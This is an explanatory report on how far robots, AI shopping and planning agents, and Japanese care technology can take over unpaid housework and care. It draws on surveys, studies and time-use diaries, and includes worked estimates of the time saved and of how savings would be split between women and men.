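Humanoid robots mainly tidy, make beds and fold laundry. They do some kitchen work but hardly any cooking, which takes more of Americans' time than any other household activity. The panel gave cooking and cleaning nearly the same five-year forecast, but progress on the two has been very uneven.

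A robot with these results would do roughly 9% to 15% of a person's unpaid work, compared with the panel's average of 27% for all 17 tasks. This assumes the person does three hours of unpaid work a day, including 30 minutes of tidying, making beds and folding. If the robot finishes 56% of these jobs and the person does the rest from scratch, the robot does about 17 minutes of the work, or 9% of the day's total. If the person only has to deal with the toys and towels it missed, it does about 27 minutes, or 15%. Both figures leave out the time spent setting up and checking the robot.

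The percentage would reach 27% only if it included older machines such as robot vacuums and dishwashers, or if software took over much of the shopping and paperwork. The robots themselves are improving quickly enough that the percentage could be quite different in a year or two. Rivière and Denain think there would be a large market for a $20,000 robot that could fold laundry and clean with over 90% reliability. Figure's robot is probably close to that reliability when handling a single toy or towel, but well short of it for a whole job in an unfamiliar home.

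National time diaries won't show any of this yet. Hart reports that about 7,000 humanoids went into industrial and professional use worldwide in 2025, compared with tens of millions of robot vacuums shipped. Even if Tau grew a thousandfold, diaries couldn't distinguish its robots from human cleaners. Tau also requires an adult to stay home for the whole visit, so a customer who cleans for an hour less may not be free to go out during that hour.

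## AI assistants for shopping, planning and household administration

Ordering groceries, comparing insurance quotes and booking a dentist require no physical work, so software could take over these tasks long before robots can load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar home. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' expert panel shared this expectation, giving its highest ten-year automation estimates to grocery shopping (59%), using services (52%) and other shopping (50%). Its five-year estimates for these tasks, 45%, 37% and 39% respectively, should be easier to test than those for cooking or cleaning, because anyone with a phone can ask an assistant to plan a week's meals.

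### The four steps of household thinking

Much of the effort of shopping goes into working out what to buy. Daminger (2019) called this kind of work cognitive labour in *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* and divided it into four steps: anticipating a need, identifying options, deciding, and monitoring the result. Daminger compares it to "project management for the household" in RNZ's *The four stages of the mental load explained*.

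The division of cognitive labor into anticipating, identifying, deciding and monitoring comes from interviews with 70 college-educated parents, who had each written down every decision unrelated to their jobs over 24 hours. Behavioral Scientist's *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters* gives the example of Chelsea, whose toddler was waking up earlier every morning. She noticed the pattern and foresaw that she would lose sleep (anticipating). Other parents told her about clocks that turn green when a child may get up, and she compared their features and prices (identifying). She bought an expensive one she could program from her phone (deciding), then watched whether her son stayed in bed (monitoring).

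A chatbot could have done most of the identifying in a minute or two, and it could have recommended a clock once Chelsea gave it a budget. But someone would have had to tell it that the toddler was waking early. The family would also have had to judge whether the clock had solved the problem, because that depends on how early is too early for them.

Software can anticipate a need more easily when the need leaves a digital record. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists tasks that Dots, the company's personal agents, can do without a request. A Dot might detect an unexpected rise in the internet bill, or find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and start a refund request once the user approves. The bill and the price are already in an email or on a website. The parents in Daminger's study also kept track of whether their children's nails needed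 cutting and bought winter clothes in the right size before the weather turned. An assistant can send a reminder about coats every October, but someone has to notice that a child's sleeves have become too short.

An assistant that only answers questions leaves parents to notice what is needed, which may be the most tiring step. Daminger points out that couples can put off a big decision until a convenient time, but they can't choose when to realise that the nappies are running out, and the thought may come in the middle of a meeting.

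In a newsletter post written before Dots existed, Daminger doubted that AI would do much to reduce the total amount of household thinking. One reason is that people who delegate a task have to explain what they want and keep the assistant up to date, which is itself cognitive labour. Daminger's assistant would need to know, for example, that she avoids meetings before 11 a.m. except with colleagues abroad, and that she wants to go for a run whenever the rain stops.

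Her other reason is that planning for a family depends on knowing and caring about its members. She thinks AI could be the best "Helper" ever, but that something human in the work would be destroyed if AI became the "Manager", who decides what is worth doing and to what standard.

The practical objection should weaken as assistants learn more from people's calendars and past orders. The second objection seems to be mostly about what a family would lose rather than what software can do. Some rich families already pay a household manager to plan and book for them, so under the third-party criterion much of this planning is work that someone else can do. But many parents may want to choose birthday presents themselves, which would limit adoption even if the assistant chose well.

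### What people ask chatbots outside work

People use chatbots at home at least as much as in their jobs. Blank and colleagues cite an American survey from late 2024 in which 33.7% of respondents had used generative AI outside work, while 26.4% of employed respondents had used it at work. They also cite an OpenAI report that 69% of messages in the consumer version of ChatGPT were unrelated to work. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025, based on OpenAI's analysis of 100,000 anonymized conversations. Personal use of Claude, another chatbot, grew from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, according to a March report by Anthropic (2026), partly because students did less coursework while on holiday.

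"Personal" use covers much more than unpaid work. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that emotional support, medical questions and investment advice all took a larger share of conversations at weekends, and that personal creative writing was mostly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. Some conversations involve household tasks. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on a typical day in May. These figures compare one time with another, so they don't show what share of conversations is about housework.

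The same report found that 25% of personal conversations produce an explanation and 22% a recommendation, while only 6% produce a document. In Daminger's terms, people mostly use chatbots to identify options. Someone who asks for a recipe at 6 p.m. has probably already shopped and is about to cook.

Assistants should spread much faster than robots because they cost so little. In Axios' *AI moves into family life* (2026), Sarah Dooley, who runs a business teaching mothers to use AI, describes the cost and technical knowledge barriers for families as "next to nothing". Even so, adoption has been uneven. In Blank and colleagues' records of home computers, 16.3% of American households had tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024, including 24.1% of the youngest group of households and 10.6% of the oldest. These figures understate total AI use because the records leave out phones.

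### Agents that buy and book

A chatbot can recommend a washing machine, but someone still has to order it and arrange the delivery. Newer agents can do some of that work too. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in late September 2026 to compete with Muse, a similar agent from Meta (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to everyone on its Plus plan.

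Fewer people can let a Dot pay for purchases. ChatGPT Wallet, which allows this, opened in November to a limited number of adult American subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026).

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is about 3% of people aged 15 or over. Americans spent an average of 41 minutes a day on purchasing in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If every Muse user cut their purchasing time by 40%, the population average would fall by about half a minute a day. The real effect is probably smaller, since many people who set up an account won't use it for shopping.

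Both agents also arrived slightly too late for the panel's five-year forecasts, the last of which fell due in June 2026. A strict judge would count them only towards the ten-year forecasts.

### Whether assistants have saved any time

Heavy use shows that people find chatbots helpful, but not that they spend less time on housework. A parent may ask a chatbot for ten dinner ideas and spend longer choosing than before. Blank and colleagues noted in March 2026 that surveys and laboratory experiments had not measured how private use of AI changes what households do. Their own browsing study seems to come closest to measuring this.

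The extra leisure browsing must have taken time from activities the records don't cover, such as phone use, television or offline chores, because total browsing time rose about 3.5-fold in the same estimates and productive browsing on the same computer did not fall. The rise in leisure browsing therefore doesn't by itself show that people saved time on chores.

The researchers infer that households got more done in the same number of productive minutes. If so, the benefit may have been better results, as it was for Cowan's families, who got cleaner clothes. For example, a family that researches its holiday twice as thoroughly in the same hour gets a better holiday but no more free time.

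The study also suggests that few households used ChatGPT for shopping before 2025. In the half-hour around each use of ChatGPT, people spent about 80% of their browsing time on productive sites. Teaching platforms, writing tools and job sites were unusually common in that period, while Amazon and eBay were unusually rare. Households that adopted ChatGPT spent a much smaller share of their browsing on search engines. The share on shopping sites fell by 2.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change. The data end in December 2024, so they don't cover agents that can shop.

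According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers themselves discourage readers from drawing conclusions about how people spend their unpaid hours overall.

Individual users report much larger savings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) interviewed a mother who types her supermarket's special offers into a meal-planning app called Ollie and gets back recipes that suit her vegetarian family. She estimated that it saves her up to five hours of planning a week, or 43 minutes a day, which is about four times the planning time American women record in time diaries. Her estimate could still be right, because diaries miss a lot of planning and she may plan far more than average, but it can't be generalized to the whole population.

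AI companies also have a reason to encourage high estimates of automation. Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025) reports that they are marketing free assistants, or ones much cheaper than hiring a person, to overwhelmed mothers.

A convincing test would give an assistant to half of a group of families, chosen at random, and have every family keep diaries for a few months. The diaries would need to record planning that people do while doing something else.

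### Which minutes of grocery shopping have gone

Online grocery shopping is a useful comparison because many households could have food delivered long before chatbots existed. The table breaks one weekly shop into steps. The minutes are illustrative, and the last column assumes an assistant that drafts the list from past orders and fills the basket.

| Step | In the shop | Home delivery | Delivery with an AI assistant |
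|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the cupboards, making a list | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Travelling | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing, or checking the basket | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Paying and packing | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Carrying the bags in | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Putting the food away | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dealing with wrong or missing items | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total minutes** | **85** | **50** | **30** |

Home delivery saves this household 35 minutes of unpaid work, but little of that work is automated. An employee or contractor takes the food off the shelves and a driver brings it to the door, and the household pays for this directly or through the price of the food.

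The AI assistant saves another 20 minutes. Whether this confirms the panel's forecast depends on the starting point. For a household that already orders online, the assistant cuts the remaining time by 40%, close to the five-year forecast of 45%. Compared with a trip to the shop, the assistant alone saves only 24%, but delivery and the assistant together save 65%, more than the experts expected by 2031. The assistant clearly fits the panel's broad definition of automation, but delivery is harder to classify because an online supermarket may use AI to plan its drivers' routes.

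The savings also depend on how the household shopped before and how often it orders. If the supermarket is on the way home from work and stopping there adds only 5 minutes of travel, delivery saves 20 minutes instead of 35. If ordering becomes so easy that the household places two smaller orders a week, at 20 minutes each, it spends 40 minutes instead of 30.

Even with free, perfect software, this household would still spend 15 of the remaining 30 minutes carrying bags and putting food away. Removing that work would take a robot that could recognize that the yoghurt goes in the fridge and that the birthday cake should stay out of sight.

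Time diaries could make online shopping seem quicker than it is, because they will probably miss the 20 minutes someone spends choosing items while watching a film.

### Errors, unwanted purchases and checking

An agent can order the wrong size, buy cereal that a child stopped eating last month, or act on a request that the user meant as a passing thought. Time spent putting these mistakes right reduces the saving:

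*net saving per order = minutes saved − minutes spent checking − (chance of an error × minutes to fix it)*

Suppose an agent saves 10 minutes on each order and a mistake takes 40 minutes to sort out. If it gets one order in ten wrong and nobody checks, the user saves an average of 6 minutes per order. If the user spends 2 minutes checking each order and catches three-quarters of the mistakes before paying, the saving is 7 minutes, so checking is barely worthwhile. If the agent gets only one order in a hundred wrong, the user saves 9.6 minutes without checking and 7.9 with it. On these numbers, a household saves more time by letting a reliable agent reorder coffee and washing powder unsupervised.

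An agent's mistakes can waste money as well as time. A wrong packet of coffee costs a few dollars, but a flight on the wrong date could cost hundreds, so people will sensibly keep checking expensive purchases even when the agent almost never makes mistakes. They also have a reason to check its recommendations, because a company that earns money from advertisers may want users to buy things they don't need. Axios reports that OpenAI is building an advertising business.

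Asking for approval, as a Dot does before requesting a refund, prevents most unwanted purchases but interrupts the user. Twelve requests a day at half a minute each would take 6 minutes, more than half the time American women record as planning. Because the requests come whenever the agent is ready, they could also be as hard to schedule as the worries it was supposed to take over, such as those about nappies.

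Household paperwork may need more checking than shopping because mistakes can go unnoticed for longer. A wrong item in a grocery order is obvious when someone unpacks the bag, but a family might not discover that an agent let their home insurance lapse until they try to make a claim.

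## Machines in the care of children and older people

Forecasters expect machines to take over less care than housework. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' panel, for example, expected 28% of care and 44% of housework to be automated within ten years. Japan is the best place to check such estimates, because its government has supported care robots since the early 2010s and few other countries use them widely. Most of the Japanese evidence comes from nursing homes with paid staff, so it is an uncertain guide to unpaid care of older people at home, and even more uncertain for childcare.

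### Japan's programme for care robots

In 2024, 29.3% of Japan's population was 65 or older. The country had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022 and will need about 2.72 million by 2040, according to its health ministry. The work is hard on the back and poorly paid. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 63 yen more than the average minimum wage.

Japan's health and economy ministries listed priority areas for care robots in 2012 and began subsidizing their development the next year. According to *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), the government's 2015 robot strategy aimed to raise the share of people willing to use robots when providing care from 60% to 80%, and to protect care workers' backs by using robots to move residents between bed and wheelchair.

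From 2015, Japan's prefectures could also help nursing homes buy care robots. In 2017 they typically paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. By fiscal 2025, the ministry capped the subsidy at 1 million yen for a lifting or bathing device and 300,000 yen for most others. *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan* (Marshall, 2023) reports that the national government had spent over $300 million by 2018, when the world market for nursing and care robots was worth only $48 million.

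"Care robot" covers a wide range of devices, including sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed. In 2024 two Japanese ministries renamed their list "care technology" and said devices should work in people's own homes as well as in institutions. The emphasis has since moved towards sensors and software. A health ministry briefing from August 2026 says a 22 billion yen support budget will concentrate on monitoring devices, software for care records and staff intercoms, because these have been shown to save working time. The government wants care providers to become at least 20% more efficient by 2040.

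### Which devices nursing homes kept

The best recent figures on uptake come from a health ministry survey conducted from September to November 2025. The survey received responses from 6,875 care providers, 35% of those contacted. The table compares residential and overnight services with services that send workers to people's homes.

| Device | Residential services that had introduced it | Home-visit services that had introduced it | Adopters no longer using it | Average cost per device |
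|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 254,000 yen |
| Bathing | 26.2% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 3,318,000 yen |
| Lifting and transfer | 15.8% | 2.4% | 18.7% | 570,000 yen |
| Walking and mobility | 4.4% | 0.3% | 11.8% | 518,000 yen |
| Communication | 2.9% | 0.7% | 18.8% | 394,000 yen |
| Toileting | 2.2% | 0.3% | 12.8% | 418,000 yen |

The share of residential services using monitoring technology rose from 30.0% in fiscal 2022 to 47.2% in 2025, and very few providers that try it stop using it. Nearly a fifth of the providers that had introduced lifting or communication devices, the machines that most resemble the popular idea of a robot carer, no longer used them.

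The benefits that providers reported also varied by device. Among those with lifting devices, 84% said the devices had reduced physical or mental strain on staff, but only 39% said they had made the work more efficient. For monitoring devices, the figures were 78% and 67%. A hoist that is no faster than lifting by hand can therefore still be worth having because it spares the carer's back, a benefit that a time diary wouldn't show.

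Monitoring changed what staff did at night much more than how many worked. Of the 2,705 providers still using it, 40% had replaced some regular rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, and 36% had made their rounds less frequent. Only 3.3% had cut the number of staff on duty at night, when someone still has to be there to respond to alarms.

### Whether robots reduce the need for staff

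Eggleston and colleagues tried to measure how robots affect staffing, using a 2017 national survey of 857 nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because well-run homes may be better at both buying robots and keeping staff, while other homes may buy robots because they can't find staff.

To get around this, they used an instrumental variable, the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidize per nursing home, which ranged from zero to 1.16. If prefectures chose their plans for reasons unrelated to staffing, it was close to chance that homes in some prefectures were more likely to have robots than homes in others. Differences in staffing between prefectures with larger and smaller planned subsidies would then show the robots' effect on staffing.

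By this method, homes with robots had 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and 26% more staff in total. They were also less likely to report problems keeping staff. All the increase came from "non-regular" employees, who have flexible contracts and often work part-time.

The result is evidence against the fear that robots quickly replace care workers, but it doesn't show how much work the robots did, because the survey didn't record hours. A home that replaces 4 people working 40 hours a week with 8 working 20 employs 4 more people but provides the same number of hours of care. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that total hours per resident could have risen or fallen.

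The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The average home had 42 care workers, so 28% more means about 12 extra people, which is a lot to attribute to bed sensors or a lifting aid. A simple comparison with controls gave only 3% to 8% more staff. The researchers explain the gap by suggesting that homes with hiring problems were more likely to buy robots, which would make the simple comparison too low. Alternatively, the prefectures with ambitious robot plans may have differed in some other way that raised part-time employment. The researchers checked many characteristics and found no significant differences, but with only 47 prefectures they could easily have missed one.

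*Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary from Shorenstein APARC, the lead author's research centre at Stanford, says the researchers compared staffing trends and could "confidently isolate" the effect of the robots. This is too strong, because the study compares homes in a single year and the survey can't be used to track the same home from one year to the next.

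A second study by three of the same researchers followed homes over time, surveying them in early 2020 and 2022. Its estimates are much smaller. According to a summary published by the Cato Institute, doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 3% more care staff, or 1.2 people. Homes that added robots also restrained residents less and had fewer cases of bed sores, but mobility robots were associated with more falls. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, found that as robots did more of certain tasks, workers shifted their effort to "human touch" tasks. These are correlations, and the pandemic fell between the two surveys, but they are consistent with the ministry's figures on night rounds. The homes seem to have used the time saved to provide more or better care, much as earlier households used the washing machine to keep their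 clothes cleaner.

Managers may also rate the machines more highly than the workers who use them do. Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in January 2020, and 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey they cite, only 42% of workers who had used such robots said so. The questions weren't identical, but the gap is large, so forecasters who rely on managers' reports should probably allow for it.

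### The care home that turned down three robots

The anthropologist James Wright studied the same programme for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). He spent three months with engineers at the national research institute that ran the government's care robot project, then seven months at a nursing home he calls Sakura. The home tried three robots for six weeks each: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a furry robot seal; and Pepper, a humanoid that led recreation sessions.

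Staff rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, although it should have been the easiest to persuade them to use. In a conversation with the anthropologist Jason Danely, which Danely published in *Relatives and Robots*, Wright says that over 80% of the home's care workers reported back pain. Residents who couldn't stand needed lifting about eight times a day. But staff wanted to care with their own hands, and one said the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage".

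The robots also created work for staff, who had to clean, store, update and move them, which left less time for residents. Some residents enjoyed Paro, but Marshall says the robots were worth little to residents unless a member of staff took part as well. Using them this way saved no staff time. The director decided that none of the three had reduced the workload enough to be worth keeping.

Wright studied one nursing home several years ago, so his fieldwork can't show how common these reactions are. Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan* in *Pacific Affairs* cites a broader figure from the book, that only about 10% of more than 9,000 care facilities had introduced any care robot in 2019. Uptake has risen a lot since then, so the book's title seems too sweeping when applied to monitoring. But the lifting and communication robots that Wright watched fail are also the types that providers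 most often abandon, according to the ministry's 2025 survey.

Staff at Sakura weren't against technology in general. They kept records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners because nobody minded letting a machine clean the floors.

### What changes in a family home

Danely interviewed people who care for older relatives in Japan, some of them around the clock for years. Robots never came up in the interviews, and the most advanced device he saw was a button for calling an ambulance. The study was small and finished before 2022, but the low uptake among home-visit services in 2025 suggests that robots are still rare outside institutions.

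A bathing device costs less per use in a nursing home than in a family's home because more people share it. The average device costs about 3.3 million yen. If it lasts five years and a nursing home uses it to bathe 30 residents twice a week, it costs about 210 yen per bath. A family that used it to bathe one person twice a week over the same period would pay about 6,400 yen per bath, and would have to find room for the machine.

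Families can afford monitoring sensors, but the sensors save less time in a family home than in a care home. Suppose one night worker in a care home checks on 20 residents four times a night, at two minutes a visit, for a total of 160 minutes. If sensors let her make only 20 visits of four minutes each, to residents who need something, she saves 80 minutes and can spend them on other people. A daughter who checks on her father twice a night for five minutes can save at most 10 minutes. She may value the unbroken sleep far more than the time saved, but every false alarm will wake her, and she still can't spend the night elsewhere.

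A nursing home can also have one trained person look after the machines for the whole building, while a family carer has to learn to use a hoist, charge it and find out why it has stopped, often while somebody is waiting to get out of bed. But a family has no second worker to call for a heavy lift, so a hoist may make a bigger difference to what the carer can do than it would in a nursing home.

Care machines could even increase unpaid work. If a hoist lets an 80-year-old woman lift her husband safely, he may stay at home for another year instead of moving to a nursing home. Both of them may want this, but she will do hundreds of extra hours of care. A forecast that counts only the minutes saved per lift would wrongly predict a decrease in unpaid work.

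Family carers seem fairly open to robots helping with the physical side of care. Eggleston and colleagues cite a Hungarian survey in which unpaid carers most valued robots that could support movement, help with daily tasks and call for help in an emergency. The carers were more hesitant about using robots for feeding and personal care.

### Children: physical care, teaching, supervision and company

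Machines affect the various kinds of childcare very differently, and the contrast is clearest between teaching and physical care, such as changing nappies, bathing and dressing. Physical care needs a robot that can safely handle a small, wriggling child. The robots in the previous sections manage to fold four towels about six times in ten, and handling a toddler is much harder.

Teaching needs only software, so an AI tutor can already do part of it. Whether this saves a parent's time depends on what the parent was doing. Suppose a mother spends 30 minutes on her son's maths homework: 10 getting him to sit down, 15 explaining fractions and 5 checking the answers. A tutor that explains fractions perfectly saves her at most 15 minutes. If she has to stay at the table to make sure he doesn't just copy the tutor's answers, it saves her none. To measure the effect on parents' time, a study of AI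 tutors would therefore have to record what parents did as well as how much pupils learned.

Children also need a device to use an AI tutor. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that only 3% of Japanese primary school pupils had their own computer or tablet during the pandemic school closures, compared with 33% in Britain.

Supervision takes up far more of the day than either, although parents do most of it while doing something else. A baby monitor or camera lets a parent cook or work in another room but not leave the house, because a camera can't take a coin out of a baby's mouth. Similarly, with monitors, staff in Japan's nursing homes make many fewer rounds, but almost as many staff are on duty. A monitor may also add work if it sends alerts about every sigh and roll, or if parents start checking a screen they would otherwise have done without.

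Talking toys and chatbots offer company. If a child talks to a toy for half an hour, the parent may get that long to cook without interruption, but television has offered parents the same thing for decades. In a time-use diary, the parent would record less time playing with the child and the same amount of supervision. A toy that makes up its own answers also gives parents something new to check, since they can't preview everything it will say as they could with a cartoon.

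In all three cases, automation is more likely to change what the parent does with the time than to free it up. A parent who would have spent twenty minutes explaining fractions may instead spend them cooking within earshot of the child. A forecaster could record that as twenty minutes of care automated, and the parent might well be glad of the change, but would have no more free time and be no freer to go out.

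### Fragile bodies and rare emergencies

One technical explanation for the low forecasts is that robots handling people have to be much more reliable than robots handling dishes. A robot that lifted someone eight times a day, and did it safely 99.9% of the time, would be more reliable than any of the household robots described earlier. It would still fail about three times a year, and any of those failures could break a hip. At 99.99%, it would fail about once every three and a half years.

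Reliability on this scale is also hard to prove. As a rough statistical rule, if a machine completes *n* attempts without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that it fails less often than 3 times in *n*. Showing that a robot drops people less than once in 100,000 lifts would therefore take about 300,000 lifts without an accident:

*attempts needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable failure rate*

One household would need about a hundred years to make that many lifts. A thousand households could do it in five or six weeks, but they would first have to trust a robot not yet shown to be safe, and the company would have to accept liability. Simulations and tests with dummies can help, but they don't reproduce the way a person with dementia might panic and pull away.

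Emergencies cause a related problem. An hour spent watching a two-year-old is usually uneventful, and a machine could do everything the adult does. But the parent is also there for the one hour in a thousand when the child chokes. No sensible parent would leave the child with a robot that couldn't handle that hour, even if it managed the other 999 perfectly and so appeared to have automated 99.9% of the time.

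The technical argument should weaken as robots improve. It also applies much more to some devices than to others. If a bed sensor fails, a nursing home is no worse off than before, provided that staff still make some rounds. In the ministry's survey, 78% of providers with monitoring still made regular rounds for residents who needed visits at night.

### Care as a relationship

Economists such as Susan Himmelweit and Nancy Folbre argue that the relationship between the carer and the person cared for is part of what care provides. A bathroom is just as clean if a robot cleans it, but a robot that sits with a frightened child at night gives the child something different from what a parent would have given, even if the robot is physically safe.

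Wright similarly criticises the engineers for treating care as a series of separate physical and verbal steps, such as moving, feeding and cleaning a body. He calls this view "algorithmic care". Care described this way seems like something a robot can do. But a worker who lifts a resident may also be reassuring her and noticing that she has lost weight. Danely found that family carers in Japan talked most about "touch and the body and close physical proximity". Japan's health ministry accepts part of this argument in its briefing on the country's robot programme, stating as a principle that care takes place between people and rests on the relationship between carer and user.

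If replacing the carer changes what the person receives, then hiring a nanny changes it too. This raises a question about the third-party criterion, which counts care as work because a household could pay someone else to do it. The usual answer is that a nanny can come to know and love a child. Marshall quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle's judgement that robots may one day care for us but will never care *about* us. On that view, a paid carer is an imperfect substitute for a parent, and a machine is a much worse one.

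The argument is convincing for comforting a child, but less so for the lifting, waiting and watching that make up a great deal of care. A husband who sits up until 2 a.m. in case his wife tries to walk to the bathroom is showing devotion, but it is hard to see what she would lose if he slept and a sensor woke him if she got up. Their relationship may even improve if he is less exhausted. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's finding about "human touch" tasks is consistent with this, although their data come from paid staff.

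People who need care may also prefer a machine for some of the most personal tasks. An old man might much rather use a toilet that helps him with his trousers than ask his daughter. Most of the objections above come from carers, including the staff at Sakura, nurses, and the relatives in the Hungarian survey. Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which feeding robots let patients eat more independently, and some people would surely value that independence more than being fed by a kind person. Forecasts of acceptance would be better if researchers asked the people who receive the care.

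Defenders of care robots also point out that the alternative may be no care at all. Many people in Japan will face that choice if the country is short of 570,000 care workers in 2040. This is a strong reply where the shortage is real and lasting, but governments can affect its size. Wright argues that low wages are a major cause of it, and that politicians have presented the choice as between robots and foreigners. In 2017 only 213 foreigners passed the exam to become certified care workers, compared with 65,000 Japanese. Marshall doubts that slightly higher pay would be enough, because a tax threshold discourages many married women from working longer hours.

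Each explanation for the low forecasts therefore seems right about only some kinds of care. The technical one applies to lifting and bathing but may weaken over time, while the relational one applies to comfort, play and conversation and probably won't weaken. Neither gives much reason to expect machines to do badly at watching a sleeping adult, the care task they have spread to fastest.

### Why the scores for childcare differ so much

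Published estimates of how far machines could take over childcare range from 0.3%, the Japanese score borrowed from paid jobs, to 56%, the English score. The English score is high mainly because its method understates the differences between jobs, so forecasters would do better to ignore it.

The other estimates differ because they measure different things. The Japanese score and Frey and Osborne's 8.4% are probabilities that machines could do the whole job. A childminder feeds, comforts, teaches and keeps watch, and a machine would have to do all of these to do the job. The method also treats a high rating for "assisting and caring for others" as a sign that a job is hard to automate, so the low score for childcare partly reflects the researchers' own assumption. The panel's 21% for physical childcare is a share of time, which can be well above zero even if no machine could ever be left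 alone with a child.

The low probabilities are therefore compatible with the panel's higher share. A machine that prepares bottles, rocks the cot and reads a bedtime story might handle a fifth of the minutes spent on childcare, even if there were almost no chance that it could replace the childminder.

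## How saved hours would be divided between women and men

Women do most unpaid work, so machines that take over part of it should save women more time than men. It is much less clear whether women and men would share the remaining work more equally. In the weekday diaries that Hertog and colleagues used, which cover people aged 20 to 59, Japanese women average 292 minutes of unpaid work a day and Japanese men 53. In the UK, women average 290 minutes and men 141.

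Using the automation scores for paid jobs, Hertog and colleagues estimate that a Japanese woman could save up to 3.5 hours on a weekday and a British woman about 3. A British man could save about an hour and a half, and a Japanese man just under an hour. These are averages for people who do at least some unpaid work. Japanese women in this group average 5.5 hours of it a day.

### Minutes saved and shares of the work

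If machines halved everyone's unpaid work, the weekday gap between Japanese women and men would fall from 239 minutes to about 120, but women would still do 85% of the work, because halving both numbers doesn't change their ratio. In the UK, the gap would fall from 149 minutes to about 75, and women would still do 67%. A newspaper could therefore use the same figures to report that automation will halve the gap or that it will leave inequality unchanged. The gap in minutes is a better guide to whether women will have time for a job or more sleep, while the share is a better guide to who is responsible for the home.

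The result changes if machines do chores but can't look after children. Childcare makes up 25% of Japanese women's unpaid work on weekdays and 30% of Japanese men's. In the UK it makes up 26% of women's and 18% of men's. The table assumes that machines halve the time spent on all unpaid work except childcare. The last two rows add an illustrative 20 minutes a day for loading, cleaning and correcting the machines.

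| Weekday minutes (rounded) | Japan: women / men | Gap | Women's share | UK: women / men | Gap | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 292 / 53 | 239 | 85% | 290 / 141 | 149 | 67% |
| All unpaid work halved | 146 / 27 | 120 | 85% | 145 / 71 | 75 | 67% |
| All except childcare halved | 183 / 34 | 148 | 84% | 183 / 83 | 100 | 69% |
| Same, and women run the machines | 203 / 34 | 168 | 85% | 203 / 83 | 120 | 71% |
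| Same, and men run the machines | 183 / 54 | 128 | 77% | 183 / 103 | 80 | 64% |

Automating housework but not childcare would leave a larger gap in minutes between women and men than halving all unpaid work would, but it would barely change women's share. Even if machines did all the chores and none of the childcare, women would do 82% of the remaining work in Japan and 75% in the UK.

Who runs the machines matters more. If Japanese men took on those 20 minutes, women's share would fall by 7 points, although the men would then do slightly more unpaid work than they do now. There is little evidence about who would run the machines. American women record about twice as much household planning as men, which suggests that women might also end up managing the robots, but some men may prefer using a robot to cleaning by hand.

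The calculation also assumes that households automate women's and men's chores at the same rate. If a couple buys a robot lawnmower but still folds laundry by hand, the husband could easily save more time than the wife.

### How many people could take a job

Hertog and colleagues also estimated how many people could take a paid job if machines did as much unpaid work as the scores indicate they could. They looked only at people aged 20 to 59 who were neither studying nor in the labour market, and who did some unpaid work between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. on weekdays. They counted anyone who would then have more than eight free hours in that twelve-hour period as a potential full-time worker, and anyone who would have between four and eight as a potential part-time worker.

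To give people the best chance of a long free stretch, the simulation removes work between noon and 4 p.m. first, then in the morning, then in the evening. Many parents still don't get eight free hours in a row. A mother who gets back from the school run at 9 a.m. and must collect her children at 3 p.m. has at most six hours in between, even if machines do all her cooking and cleaning.

| Share of all people of that sex aged 20–59 | Potential full-time workers | Potential part-time workers |
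|---|---|---|
| Japanese women | About 2% | 5–7% |
| British women | About 0.5% | About 4% |
| British men | About 1% | About 2% |
| Japanese men | About 0.3% | About 1% |

At most, 9.3% of Japanese women and 5.8% of British women could start full-time or part-time work. Hertog and colleagues say this could raise Japanese women's labour force participation from 72.8% to 80.8%, close to the Nordic level. They estimate that 615,920 women in Japan and 173,605 in the UK could work full-time. The British figure looks about twice too high, since 0.5% of the roughly 17 million British women of that age would be about 85,000.

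British and Japanese women do almost the same amount of unpaid work, but British women do more of it between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Japanese women spread theirs over more of the day, so more of them would gain eight free hours. Few Japanese men would join the labour market, because 83.8% already have jobs and about half the rest do no unpaid work on weekdays.

The women who could save the most time are also among the least likely to save enough for a job. Many women their age have small children, whose care lasts all day and is hard to automate. In the UK, hardly any women over 30 would gain enough time for full-time work. Estimates of how many younger women would gain enough time for part-time work depend heavily on the childcare score. For Japanese women in their 20s and 30s, the estimate is 2–4% with the American and Japanese scores and 4–9% with the English scores. The lower figures seem much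 more believable, given the problems with the English childcare score.

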